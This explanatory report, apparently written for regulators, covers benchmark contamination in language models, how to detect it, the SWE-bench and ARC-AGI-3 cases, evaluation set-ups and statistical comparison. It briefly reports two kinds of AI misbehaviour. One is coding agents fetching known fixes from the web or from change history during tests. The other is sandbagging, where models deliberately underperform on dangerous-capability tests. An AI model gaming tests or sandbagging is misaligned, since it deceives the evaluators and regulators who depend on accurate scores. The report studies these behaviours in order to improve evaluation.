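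Copies, paraphrases and synthetic data built from benchmark items all count as contamination and can inflate a score. Classification is harder when a model was trained on the textbook that a newly written question is based on. *Benchmark Contamination* classes this as contamination too, but a commissioner who wants to test knowledge would consider it legitimate preparation. It is a problem mainly when the test is supposed to measure reasoning about unfamiliar material.

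### How many points exposure adds

Researchers can measure how contamination affects scores by contaminating models on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of very small models from scratch, adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems, to the training data. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to the scores, but at around 100 copies the scores rose sharply. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised text rather than learned mathematics. Additional training on fresh data also weakened the effect of contamination.

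Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, tested larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and got a different result on reworded items. The experiment used 2,048 new programming tasks, each with a code name and four possible answers. Singh assigned the correct answers arbitrarily, so the models could not work them out. One version of each model learned the answers to half the tasks and another version learned the rest, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed result. Unexposed versions scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrased ones.

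The difference probably comes from what the models had to remember. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a long solution, while Singh's had to remember which short answer went with which code name, and rewording a task did not break that link. Rewording public items is therefore not a reliable fix for contamination. A regulator cannot use either experiment to work out how much to subtract from a commercial model's score, because the effect depends on the model, the number of copies and the kind of answer.

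### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to search the training data for the items, which requires access to that data. The developer cuts every benchmark item into overlapping sequences of, say, eight words and stores them in an index. A program searches each training document for these sequences and scores the overlap, usually giving more weight to rare sequences than to common phrases. The developer treats documents that score above a threshold as matches and removes them.

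*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes such a search in unusual detail. Its developers compared all their training data with 208 benchmarks and recorded the file and line of every match. The highest rate they found in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents. In a collection of 100 million documents, that rate would mean 26,000 matching documents, enough to hold many copies of a small benchmark. The developers removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they reported results, so a regulator that tested the models on one of the other 190 could not assume that its items had been removed.

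Word matching misses paraphrases, translations and most synthetic data. Some developers therefore add a search by meaning, in which a program converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. *IronLLM* (2026) combines this search with matching of five-word sequences. It counts a training example as contaminated only if its meaning and required answer both match the benchmark item's. Without the answer condition, any arithmetic story about letters might be mistaken for a copy of the benchmark item about James.

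An outsider with no access to the training data can search the web for benchmark items instead, as *BenchMarker* (2026) does. It assumes that at least one model has probably trained on any item found online. This is an easy way to decide which benchmarks to distrust, but it can't show that a particular model trained on an item, and it misses items in private collections that a developer bought.

A benchmark's makers can simplify the search by putting the same long random string, often called a canary string, in every file that contains items. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the string. An investigator can search the training data for it or, without access to the data, ask the model to complete it from the first few characters. A model can't guess a random string of 32 characters, so a correct completion shows that it was trained on text containing the string. That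 text may have been a page that discussed the string but contained no items. Missed items are a more common problem, because anyone who copies a question into a blog post is likely to leave out the string.

### Testing the model's memory

Several methods involve checking the model itself for traces of the items. Some use the probabilities the model assigns to text. At every point in a passage, a language model gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the ones that appear gives the probability of the whole passage. An evaluator needs the developer to provide these probabilities for text the evaluator chooses, which many commercial services don't do.

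One such test compares the probability the model assigns to the benchmark's items in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in each of 99 random orders. If the published order is arbitrary and the model was not trained on the file, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to have the highest probability, so the published order ranks first only 1% of the time. Singh credits Oren and colleagues with a version that has exact guarantees against false alarms. Those guarantees fail if the order was not arbitrary, for example because the makers sorted the items by topic. The test also misses contamination if the developer shuffled the items before training or if the training data contained them separately on different web pages.

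Membership inference examines one item at a time. A common version, Min-K%, averages the log probabilities of only the least likely words in the item, such as the bottom 20%. New text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and memorised text contains fewer. The evaluator compares the item's score with scores for similar text that can't have been in the training data. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) summarises research finding that scores for training text and new text overlap heavily on modern models. Small changes of wording can also reverse a verdict, and post-training can hide the signal further. A regulator should therefore not accuse anyone on this evidence alone.

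Completion tests need only ordinary access to the model. The evaluator gives it the first half of an item and checks whether it writes the second half word for word. In a variant for multiple-choice items, the evaluator hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to supply it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng et al., 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 did this for 57% of the items it was given from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Some options are easy to guess, though. A model shown "north", "south" and "east" could supply "west" without having seen the item before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, on the same test, three leading models supplied far fewer of the hidden options in newly written items than in existing benchmarks, but still supplied some.

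A model's failure to complete a benchmark item is only weak evidence that the item was not in its training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviews several studies showing that models usually need to see a text repeatedly before they can recite it. A developer can also train a model not to recite its training data.

*Benchleaking* avoids the guessing problem by not showing the model any part of the item it might recall. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test. An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any options and the official answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong.

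| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE, a model made by the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K. In one item from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it copied the original's misspelling, "examble". This is about as conclusive as evidence from outside a company can be that ERNIE's training data contained benchmark items.

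The adjusted scores are harder to interpret because they assume that the model would have failed every leaked item if it had not seen it. This assumption cuts ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%, but its real ability is almost certainly higher. The leak count can also be far too low, because it requires a word-for-word match with the official answer. ERNIE's leak rate was only 6.1% on HumanEval+, which uses HumanEval's problems with stricter tests and its own reference solutions. A low leak rate therefore does not show that the model has not seen the problems.

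An agent, which is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, can reveal that it has seen a benchmark item in training if it states or follows rules it was never given. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, is to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, and hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range. *Benchleaking* reports that when researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, for its instructions, it listed all four ranges, though they were not in the instructions. It stated at least one apparent hidden rule in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, and harmony textbooks give similar vocal ranges, so some cases may be general knowledge. An earlier study that *Benchleaking* cites has stronger evidence. When researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule,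 the model kept following the old rule.

### Writing a parallel test

A parallel test consists of new items that match the public ones as closely as possible. It requires no access to training data or probabilities, and it measures the gap a regulator cares about, between scores on the public items and scores on the new ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known early example, GSM1k, which was built to match GSM8K.

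To build a new test comparable to GSM8K, human writers produced 2,108 problems without help from language models. Other people solved each problem independently, and the researchers discarded those where the answers differed. After further checks, they selected 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's. The most affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new test than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The models and the difficulty of the problems are now long out of date, but the method is still in use.

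Zhang and colleagues also checked whether GSM1k was harder than GSM8K. People trying to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 GSM1k problems. This sample is too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction. The researchers also tested two models whose training data was older than GSM8K, and both did about equally well on the two tests. But models that old solve very few such problems, so their scores had little room to drop. Models with similar GSM8K scores had very different gaps between the two tests, which is more persuasive evidence because a harder test would not easily explain it.

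Contamination did not fully explain the gaps either. Models that assigned GSM8K's items a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was weak. The paper gives 0.36 as both the correlation and its square, and its other statistics fit a correlation of 0.36. One of the most overfitted models assigned the items a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned GSM8K's reasoning steps from synthetic data that did not include the problems themselves.

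#### Calculating the gap

Suppose a model gets 82% of 1,000 public items right and 74% of 1,000 new, matched items. The gap is 8 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 1,000 + 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0184

The standard error of the 8-point gap is 1.84 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from 4.4 to 11.6. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the interval accounts only for chance, so it does not show what the cause was.

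A model's score could fall from 82% on the public items to 74% on new ones without contamination if the new items are harder. Suppose the model solves 94% of easy problems and 64% of hard ones. It scores 82% if 60% of the items are easy, but 74% if only a third are. Faulty marking could cause the same drop. If the tests for one in ten of the new items reject correct answers, a model that should score 82% scores about 74%. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds another possibility, that the model is used to the style of the public items but hasn't memorised any of them.

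To check whether the new items are simply harder, the evaluator needs models of similar ability that have not seen the public items. Suppose one of them scores 61% on the public items and 60% on the new ones. Its 1-point drop is an estimate of the difference in difficulty, which leaves 7 points of the suspect model's drop unexplained. This figure is more uncertain than the original drop because it depends on four scores. If their errors are independent, the interval is 1.4 to 12.6 points. Testing several unexposed models would narrow it. If the unexposed model had instead fallen from 61% to 53%, its 8-point drop would match the suspect model's, and there would be no sign of contamination.

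Finding models that haven't been exposed to a benchmark gets harder as the benchmark ages. A commissioner starting from scratch can avoid this problem by having 2,000 items written together and publishing a random 1,000 of them. The two halves then differ in difficulty only by chance, which the confidence interval already accounts for.

Recent coding results show why the control matters. DeepSWE has 113 original programming tasks, which, according to Epoch AI, were never part of the public projects they are based on. Another benchmark, MaxxBench, makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks. In *Benchleaking*'s rerun, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are consistent with narrow training on the original tasks, but they would also occur if the changes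 made the tasks harder. Only testing a model that had never trained on anything like the originals could settle which explanation is right.

### Comparing items from before and after the cut-off

Some benchmarks continually add new items, for example from programming contests. The evaluator can compare the model's scores on items from before and after its training cut-off, the date of the latest material in its training data. This comparison requires only reliable dates. A much lower score on the newer items suggests that the model had seen the older items or discussion of them.

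Comparing a model's scores on items from before and after its training cut-off requires a control, because newer items may be harder. Suppose a model scores 70% on the earlier items and 58% on the later ones, while an older model, trained before any of the items existed, scores 41% and 35%. The older model's score falls by 6 points, so difficulty probably accounts for about half of the newer model's 12-point fall. Dates can also mislead. Developers often announce only the pre-training cut-off, though post-training may include later material, and an item with a recent date may be a lightly edited old one.

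### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from public Python projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. Each task gives a model a real bug report and the code as it was before the project's programmers fixed the bug. The model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The reports, fixes and tests were all on the public web long before most current models were trained.

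OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons. The company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the official fix and could change its approach over 15 turns. A second model judged how much the answers revealed, and another check looked for hints that GPT-5 had given away. All three models reproduced exact details of some tasks. Gemini reproduced one official fix when GPT-5 had given it little more than the task's number. OpenAI is itself a tested firm, but it reported the same fault in its own model. It published examples without a rate, so its evidence shows that the leak reached all three developers' models but not how much it raised their scores.

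OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that one of its older models often failed. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82), mostly because the tests demanded details that the bug report did not mention. If no model could pass those 82 without having seen them in training, the highest score without such exposure would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this around version 4.1. A requirement that cannot be guessed thus works as an accidental marker of benchmark items in training data, although here the model may have learned about the setting from Django's release notes instead.

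Throughout the research on SWE-bench, it is hard to tell whether a model knows the benchmark or just the famous software it draws on. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file to fix from memory in up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of comparable tasks outside the benchmark. Much of the apparent recall was therefore probably familiarity with the software or good guessing.

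In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how disguising the code changes models' scores. Their software renames files and functions, reorders the code and rewrites parts of it, but leaves the bug and the program's behaviour unchanged. The disguise cut the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The 14.4-point drop is not typical, because the researchers tested that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. The new names caused most of the decline, while rewording the bug report alone had almost no effect.

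Chen and colleagues then tried the disguise on 110 tasks newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise does not make tasks harder. This evidence is weak because a loss in proportion to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could hide that. Better evidence is that the disguise increased the model's number of actions by 76% on the old tasks but by only 8% on the new ones. The old scores clearly depended on familiarity, though an experienced Django programmer would have some of that familiarity too.

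#### Answers found during the test

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Jain, who works at Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, reported a different problem with SWE-bench Pro in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An automated auditor read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting and concluded that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. The model usually found the fix on the web, and sometimes in the project's change history, which came with the task.

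When Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Based on the 63% figure, Opus had retrieved the answer in about 55% of all tasks, but it lost only 14 points, so it could evidently have solved most of those tasks without looking. Part of the loss may also come from blocking legitimate web use, such as reading documentation.

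The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that all four agent benchmarks it used exposed answers through change histories or web searches. Searching the training data would not reveal this kind of leak, so an investigator also needs the full record of what the model did during the test.

OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro because too many of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates the share at about 30%, with some tests too strict and others too lenient. Anyone who compared a model's scores on the two benchmarks to look for contamination would therefore have been comparing results from two sets of faulty tests.

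Anthropic still reports scores, but *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that the company excluded tasks that showed signs of memorisation for Claude Opus 4.7. Although this is better than ignoring the problem, scores are no longer comparable if each developer screens its own model and drops different tasks.

### What a regulator can infer and require

A positive result justifies setting the public score aside. If a model recites items with their answers, the regulator can conclude that it was trained on them, but not that the developer intended this or that the model is weak. Jain's figures show that a model can have access to an answer it didn't need to get the item right. The regulator should ask for a new test, and for the developer's records if it suspects the training was deliberate.

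Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is when the test measures dangerous abilities, and safer than it is when the test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. The direction of the error matters because, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, benchmarks will help decide which general-purpose models the EU AI Act classes as posing systemic risk.

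A negative result means only that a particular method found nothing, so its value depends on what that method can detect. The evaluator can measure this by training a small model on the items and checking whether the method catches it. For a parallel test, the confidence interval shows how much inflation is consistent with the result. With 1,000 items on each side and scores like those in the example above, a gap of 1 point has an interval from about −2.6 to 4.6, so the regulator can rule out an inflation of 8 points but not one of 3. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 3,300 items on each side.

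An inconclusive result, such as a gap of 3 points with an interval from −0.6 to 6.6, should not count against the developer or in its favour. The regulator can pay for more items or look at the training records. It often doesn't need to establish what caused the gap, because it can base its decision on the new test. If the new items are sound and suit the purpose, a score of 74% on them is usable whether or not the 82% was inflated.

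Records can settle questions that tests from outside can't. A regulator could require developers to keep:

- the sources and collection dates of the data for every stage of training, including data from contractors
- the prompts and source material behind any synthetic data
- the results of overlap searches against a list of benchmarks that the regulator chooses, with the matching rule and the file and line of each match, as in *K2-Horizon*
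- a list of what the developer removed, and from which model's training data
- a searchable copy or index of the data, so that the regulator can look for items later

The list of benchmarks should include ones that the developer doesn't plan to report. To search for held-out items without handing them over, the regulator could convert their word sequences into hashes, codes that are hard to turn back into text, and have the developer compare these with hashes of its own data. The regulator should also test the search with some items known to be on widely copied web pages. If the log shows no matches for these, the search probably doesn't work.

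## Deciding what to measure and how every model is tested

A regulator's question is usually too broad to test directly. For example, "Is this chatbot safe for people who ask about their health?" covers missed emergencies, wrong doses, privacy and much else. Whoever commissions the evaluation must narrow the question to a claim that a score could prove wrong, then choose the tasks, the scoring rule and the pass mark. A mistake at any step weakens construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk it is said to measure.

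### From a question to a pass mark

If the regulator is most worried about missed emergencies, it could test a measurable claim such as "In at least 95% of cases where an adult needs emergency care, the chatbot, at its default settings, tells them to get it immediately." This claim doesn't cover children, wrong doses or privacy, and the regulator should say so when it publishes the result.

Anonymised records from a telephone advice line would be closer to real use than medical licensing exam questions, which already exist but give the relevant facts in a doctor's vocabulary. A person having a heart attack may write that one arm feels heavy and they probably slept on it. The commissioner could sample the records at random within groups of conditions, ages and languages, so that the test includes enough cases of rare but serious conditions to measure how well models handle them.

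Two doctors could independently decide which cases are emergencies, with a third settling disagreements. In those cases, a chatbot's reply would count as right only if it clearly told the person to get emergency care now. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would score 100% under this rule alone, so the test needs a second score, the share of non-urgent cases that the chatbot sends to hospital. The regulator should keep the two scores separate, because an average could hide a dangerous number of missed emergencies.

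Unless legislation already sets the pass mark, the regulator has to justify it. One defensible basis for the 95% mark is how well the advice line's nurses do on the same cases. Before seeing any results, the regulator should fix the mark and decide how to treat sampling error. With 400 emergency cases, a chatbot that gets 97% right has a 95% confidence interval of about 95.3% to 98.7%, which supports the claim that it meets the mark. One that gets 96% right has an interval of about 94.1% to 97.9%, so its true rate may be below the mark. The second chatbot fails if the developer must prove that it meets the standard, but passes if the regulator must prove that it doesn't.

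Testing for rare failures takes many cases. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 conversations, an evaluator needs about 3,000 representative conversations with no failures. A test with 200 items cannot support that claim, even if the model passes every item.

### What reviews of existing benchmarks found

Few benchmarks follow all these steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest review so far, examined 445 benchmarks for language models. The team, led from the Oxford Internet Institute, started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine specialists then decided which papers to include and answered 21 questions about each, covering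 what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims based on it.

The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they measured, but classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. About 22% therefore had no definition and another 37% had a disputed one. The institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), puts the share without clear definitions at around half, but a contested definition isn't necessarily unclear. A paper can define "harmlessness" precisely even if many readers would define it differently.

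Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 39% took at least some of their items from readily available material. Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, to show why relying on such material is a problem. Candidates can't use calculators, so the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

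These percentages are approximate. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, including some that now appear in product announcements. Still, coding errors could not plausibly account for the gap between 16% and a majority.

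Eriksson and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reviewed about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks. They sorted the faults into nine groups: poor documentation, tests that don't measure what their makers claim, neglect of social context, narrow scope, commercial pressure, gaming, uncritical adoption of popular benchmarks, tests that models outgrow, and risks that nobody thought to test. They started from well-cited critiques and followed the citations, so their review shows which faults recur but not how common they are.

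In one of their examples, a model detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition, and the model had learned to spot the drain. Its performance fell by more than 20% without those images. In the emergency test, a model could similarly rely on the length of the notes if the advice line's staff wrote longer ones for urgent calls. The evaluator should therefore read a sample of right and wrong answers to see what the model was responding to.

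Scores from other tests provide a further check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two ideas from psychology to language models. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If chatbots' scores on the emergency test correlate as closely with their scores on a general knowledge quiz as with their scores on another emergency test, the new test may be measuring general ability. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study that found this problem in many widely used safety benchmarks. A developer could use such a benchmark to present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety.

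### What a common protocol must fix

Sound tasks are not enough, because scores also depend on the test set-up. Of 24 leading benchmarks in one study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, only four came with the scripts needed to reproduce the results. A common protocol should settle at least eight things before testing starts:

- The exact model version and its reasoning effort. A product name is not enough, because a firm can change the model behind it.
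- The full prompt, including general instructions and the required answer format. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the Bean review required structured formats such as computer-readable fields, and a model can know the answer but get the format wrong. Allowing one retry for format errors separates the two problems.
- The tools the model may use. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, turns tools off by default. Its testing policy specifically excludes web search, which could leak secret items to the web.
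- The number of attempts, and how the evaluator chooses among them. A model that solves an item 60% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 99% of the time. That figure is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer.
- The computing budget, in time, money or text generated, and what happens when it runs out.
- The treatment of refusals. If a model refuses 10% of items and gets 80% of the others right, it scores 72% when refusals count as wrong and 80% when the evaluator drops them.
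- The grading, including the version of any model that acts as judge and the number of answers that people check by hand.
- The number of runs and the grounds for a rerun. A crashed server may justify one, but the evaluator should decide this without knowing the score. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, tasks that a model leaves unfinished count as incorrect.

A company's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, depends on which tasks it counts. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it left out 23 tasks that would not run on its systems and reported a score of 54.6%. Counting those tasks as failures would have lowered the score to 52.1%.

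Two months earlier, Anthropic had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 489 tasks that ran on its own systems. The model scored 63.7% in the ordinary set-up and 70.3% when Anthropic's software generated several solutions to each task, discarded those that broke existing tests and used another model to pick the best of the rest. Both companies disclosed their methods, but their headline scores came from different tasks and different numbers of attempts. Anthropic later excluded tasks that a model seemed to have memorised, which made comparison even harder.

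A written protocol also has to match what the evaluator does. ARC Prize's policy caps spending at $10,000 for each run on its semi-private items, which are unpublished but pass through the tested companies' systems. Yet every run ARC Prize reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 cost more than $17,000. The model's importance, or something else, may justify the exception. But if an evaluator waives the cap for some models, a rival whose run it stopped at $10,000 would have grounds to complain.

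### One set-up for all, or the best for each

The hardest choice in the protocol is whether to test all models in the same set-up or each in the one that suits it best. ARC Prize has faced this choice with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The scoring compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed in tests with about 500 members of the public.

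OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

#### How memory changed the score

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how such a gap can arise. In July 2026, ARC Prize's software discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

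OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and it had the model summarise old material instead of losing it, which is known as compaction. On the public games, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of the next model showed an even larger gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs in both set-ups, using the semi-private games (costs here are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars):

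| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapted score | Standard cost | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapted set-up was cheaper at every level of effort, so its higher scores did not come from a larger computing budget. Effort also mattered much less when the model could keep its reasoning. Oddly, in the standard set-up, the model did worse at low effort than with none. ARC Prize uses a single run, so this could be a real feature of the model's behaviour or chance.

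The small differences between the adapted scores matter because OpenAI could choose which one to advertise. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that a draft of the launch announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.99%. OpenAI described such changes as normal checking before publication. The two figures closely match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort, so OpenAI probably switched from one result to the other. Picking the best of six single runs slightly inflates the score, for the same reason that entering several variants on a leaderboard does. More importantly, the opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the 99.9% without mentioning the set-up or the 62.7%.

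#### The set-up can change the winner

The choice of set-up can also reverse a ranking. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard set-up, almost nine points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary page with one figure for each model, puts GPT-6.2 ahead, at 100% to Fable 5.2's 97.72%. The page doesn't state the set-up, but Fable's figure presumably comes from one adapted to Anthropic's models.

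ARC Prize defends the standard set-up as fair because it compares models through the same minimal interface, and believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. However, identical software does not guarantee equal treatment. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. A set-up that deletes a model's reasoning most heavily penalises models trained to rely on that reasoning.

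If each developer can choose the best set-up, it could build software around the test's format or spend far more per item than any customer would. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet proposed a limit after OpenAI published its July results. According to The Decoder, he would accept general-purpose settings that are available to every customer, but not software that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. Providers could use different settings as long as they reported them and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels the set-up on its detailed pages.

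Comparisons also have to use the same test items. The headline claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5 compared OpenAI's figure of 38.3% for Sol with 30.2% for Opus. OpenAI's figure came from the 25 public games, while the Opus figure matches its result on ARC Prize's official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private games. The two sets differ in difficulty, so the comparison did not show which model was better, even leaving aside the differences in set-up.

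#### Different answers for safety and for markets

A safety regulator that wants to know whether a model could help with something dangerous should test it in the strongest set-up a determined user could assemble. If the regulator required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80% on some hazardous task, a model with Astra's results would need them when tested in the adapted set-up but not in the standard one, where Astra scored 62.7%.

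Chollet's limit makes sense for a test of general reasoning but would be a mistake in a safety test, because a criminal can build software for one particular purpose. ARC Prize also tried letting Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model built separate programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting patrols. A safety test should allow this kind of tool-building if users could do the same.

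The developer's incentives also differ, because every firm wants its model to do well in a market comparison but may prefer a low score in a test of dangerous abilities. A model can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when instructed to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, did so while keeping their scores on harmless tests. The evaluator therefore needs to work independently to draw out the model's best performance, and should not treat a low score from the developer's set-up as an upper limit on the model's abilities.

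Refusals need separate treatment for the same reason. When a model declines to answer, the evaluator learns something about its safeguards but not whether it could have done the task. The evaluator should test the public version to see how often the safeguards hold, and ask for a version without them to see what the model could do if they failed.

A market comparison should test models in the set-up that customers can buy at a stated price. ChatGPT users get a product in which OpenAI has already switched on retained reasoning and compaction. A business that builds its own software may use a model in a plainer form, or switch between suppliers through one common interface, so results from the standard set-up may be more relevant to it. An authority comparing products for both groups should publish results from both set-ups.

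Evaluators can still standardise results from each model's best set-up if all developers work under the same written rules. The evaluator could give each firm the same practice items, preparation time and spending limit per item, and allow only features that any customer can use. Each firm would then hand over its settings, and the evaluator would run the test on items that no firm had seen. Small developers may not have engineers to spare for this, so the evaluator should offer to tune their set-ups. Otherwise the result would partly measure how much each firm spent preparing for the test.

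### Telling a real lead from chance

Suppose two models take the same 500-item test under a sound protocol. Model A scores 74% and Model B scores 70%. If the evaluator has only these totals and treats them as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 500 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 500) = 0.028

Model A leads by 4 points with a standard error of about 2.8, so the 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 9.6. Model B could be slightly better, so an evaluator with no other information should not rank one above the other.

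But the models answered the same items, and that provides more information. Some items are easy for both models and some are too hard for both. These items say nothing about which model is better, so the evaluator can look only at those where one model was right and the other wrong. Two possible patterns produce the same totals:

| | Models often agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 330 | 270 |
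| Only A right | 40 | 100 |
| Only B right | 20 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 110 | 50 |
| Standard error of the 4-point lead | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 95% interval | 1.0 to 7.0 | −1.2 to 9.2 |

When the models often agree, A wins 40 of the 60 items that separate them. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven less than 2% of the time, so A's lead is probably real. When they often disagree, A wins 100 out of 180, which could easily be luck. The formula for the standard error uses only the two middle counts, *b* and *c*, and the number of items, *n*:

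standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

The evaluator can therefore settle some close comparisons without writing new items, provided it keeps each model's result on every item. A commissioner should make keeping these results a condition of the contract, because nobody can recover them from two published totals.

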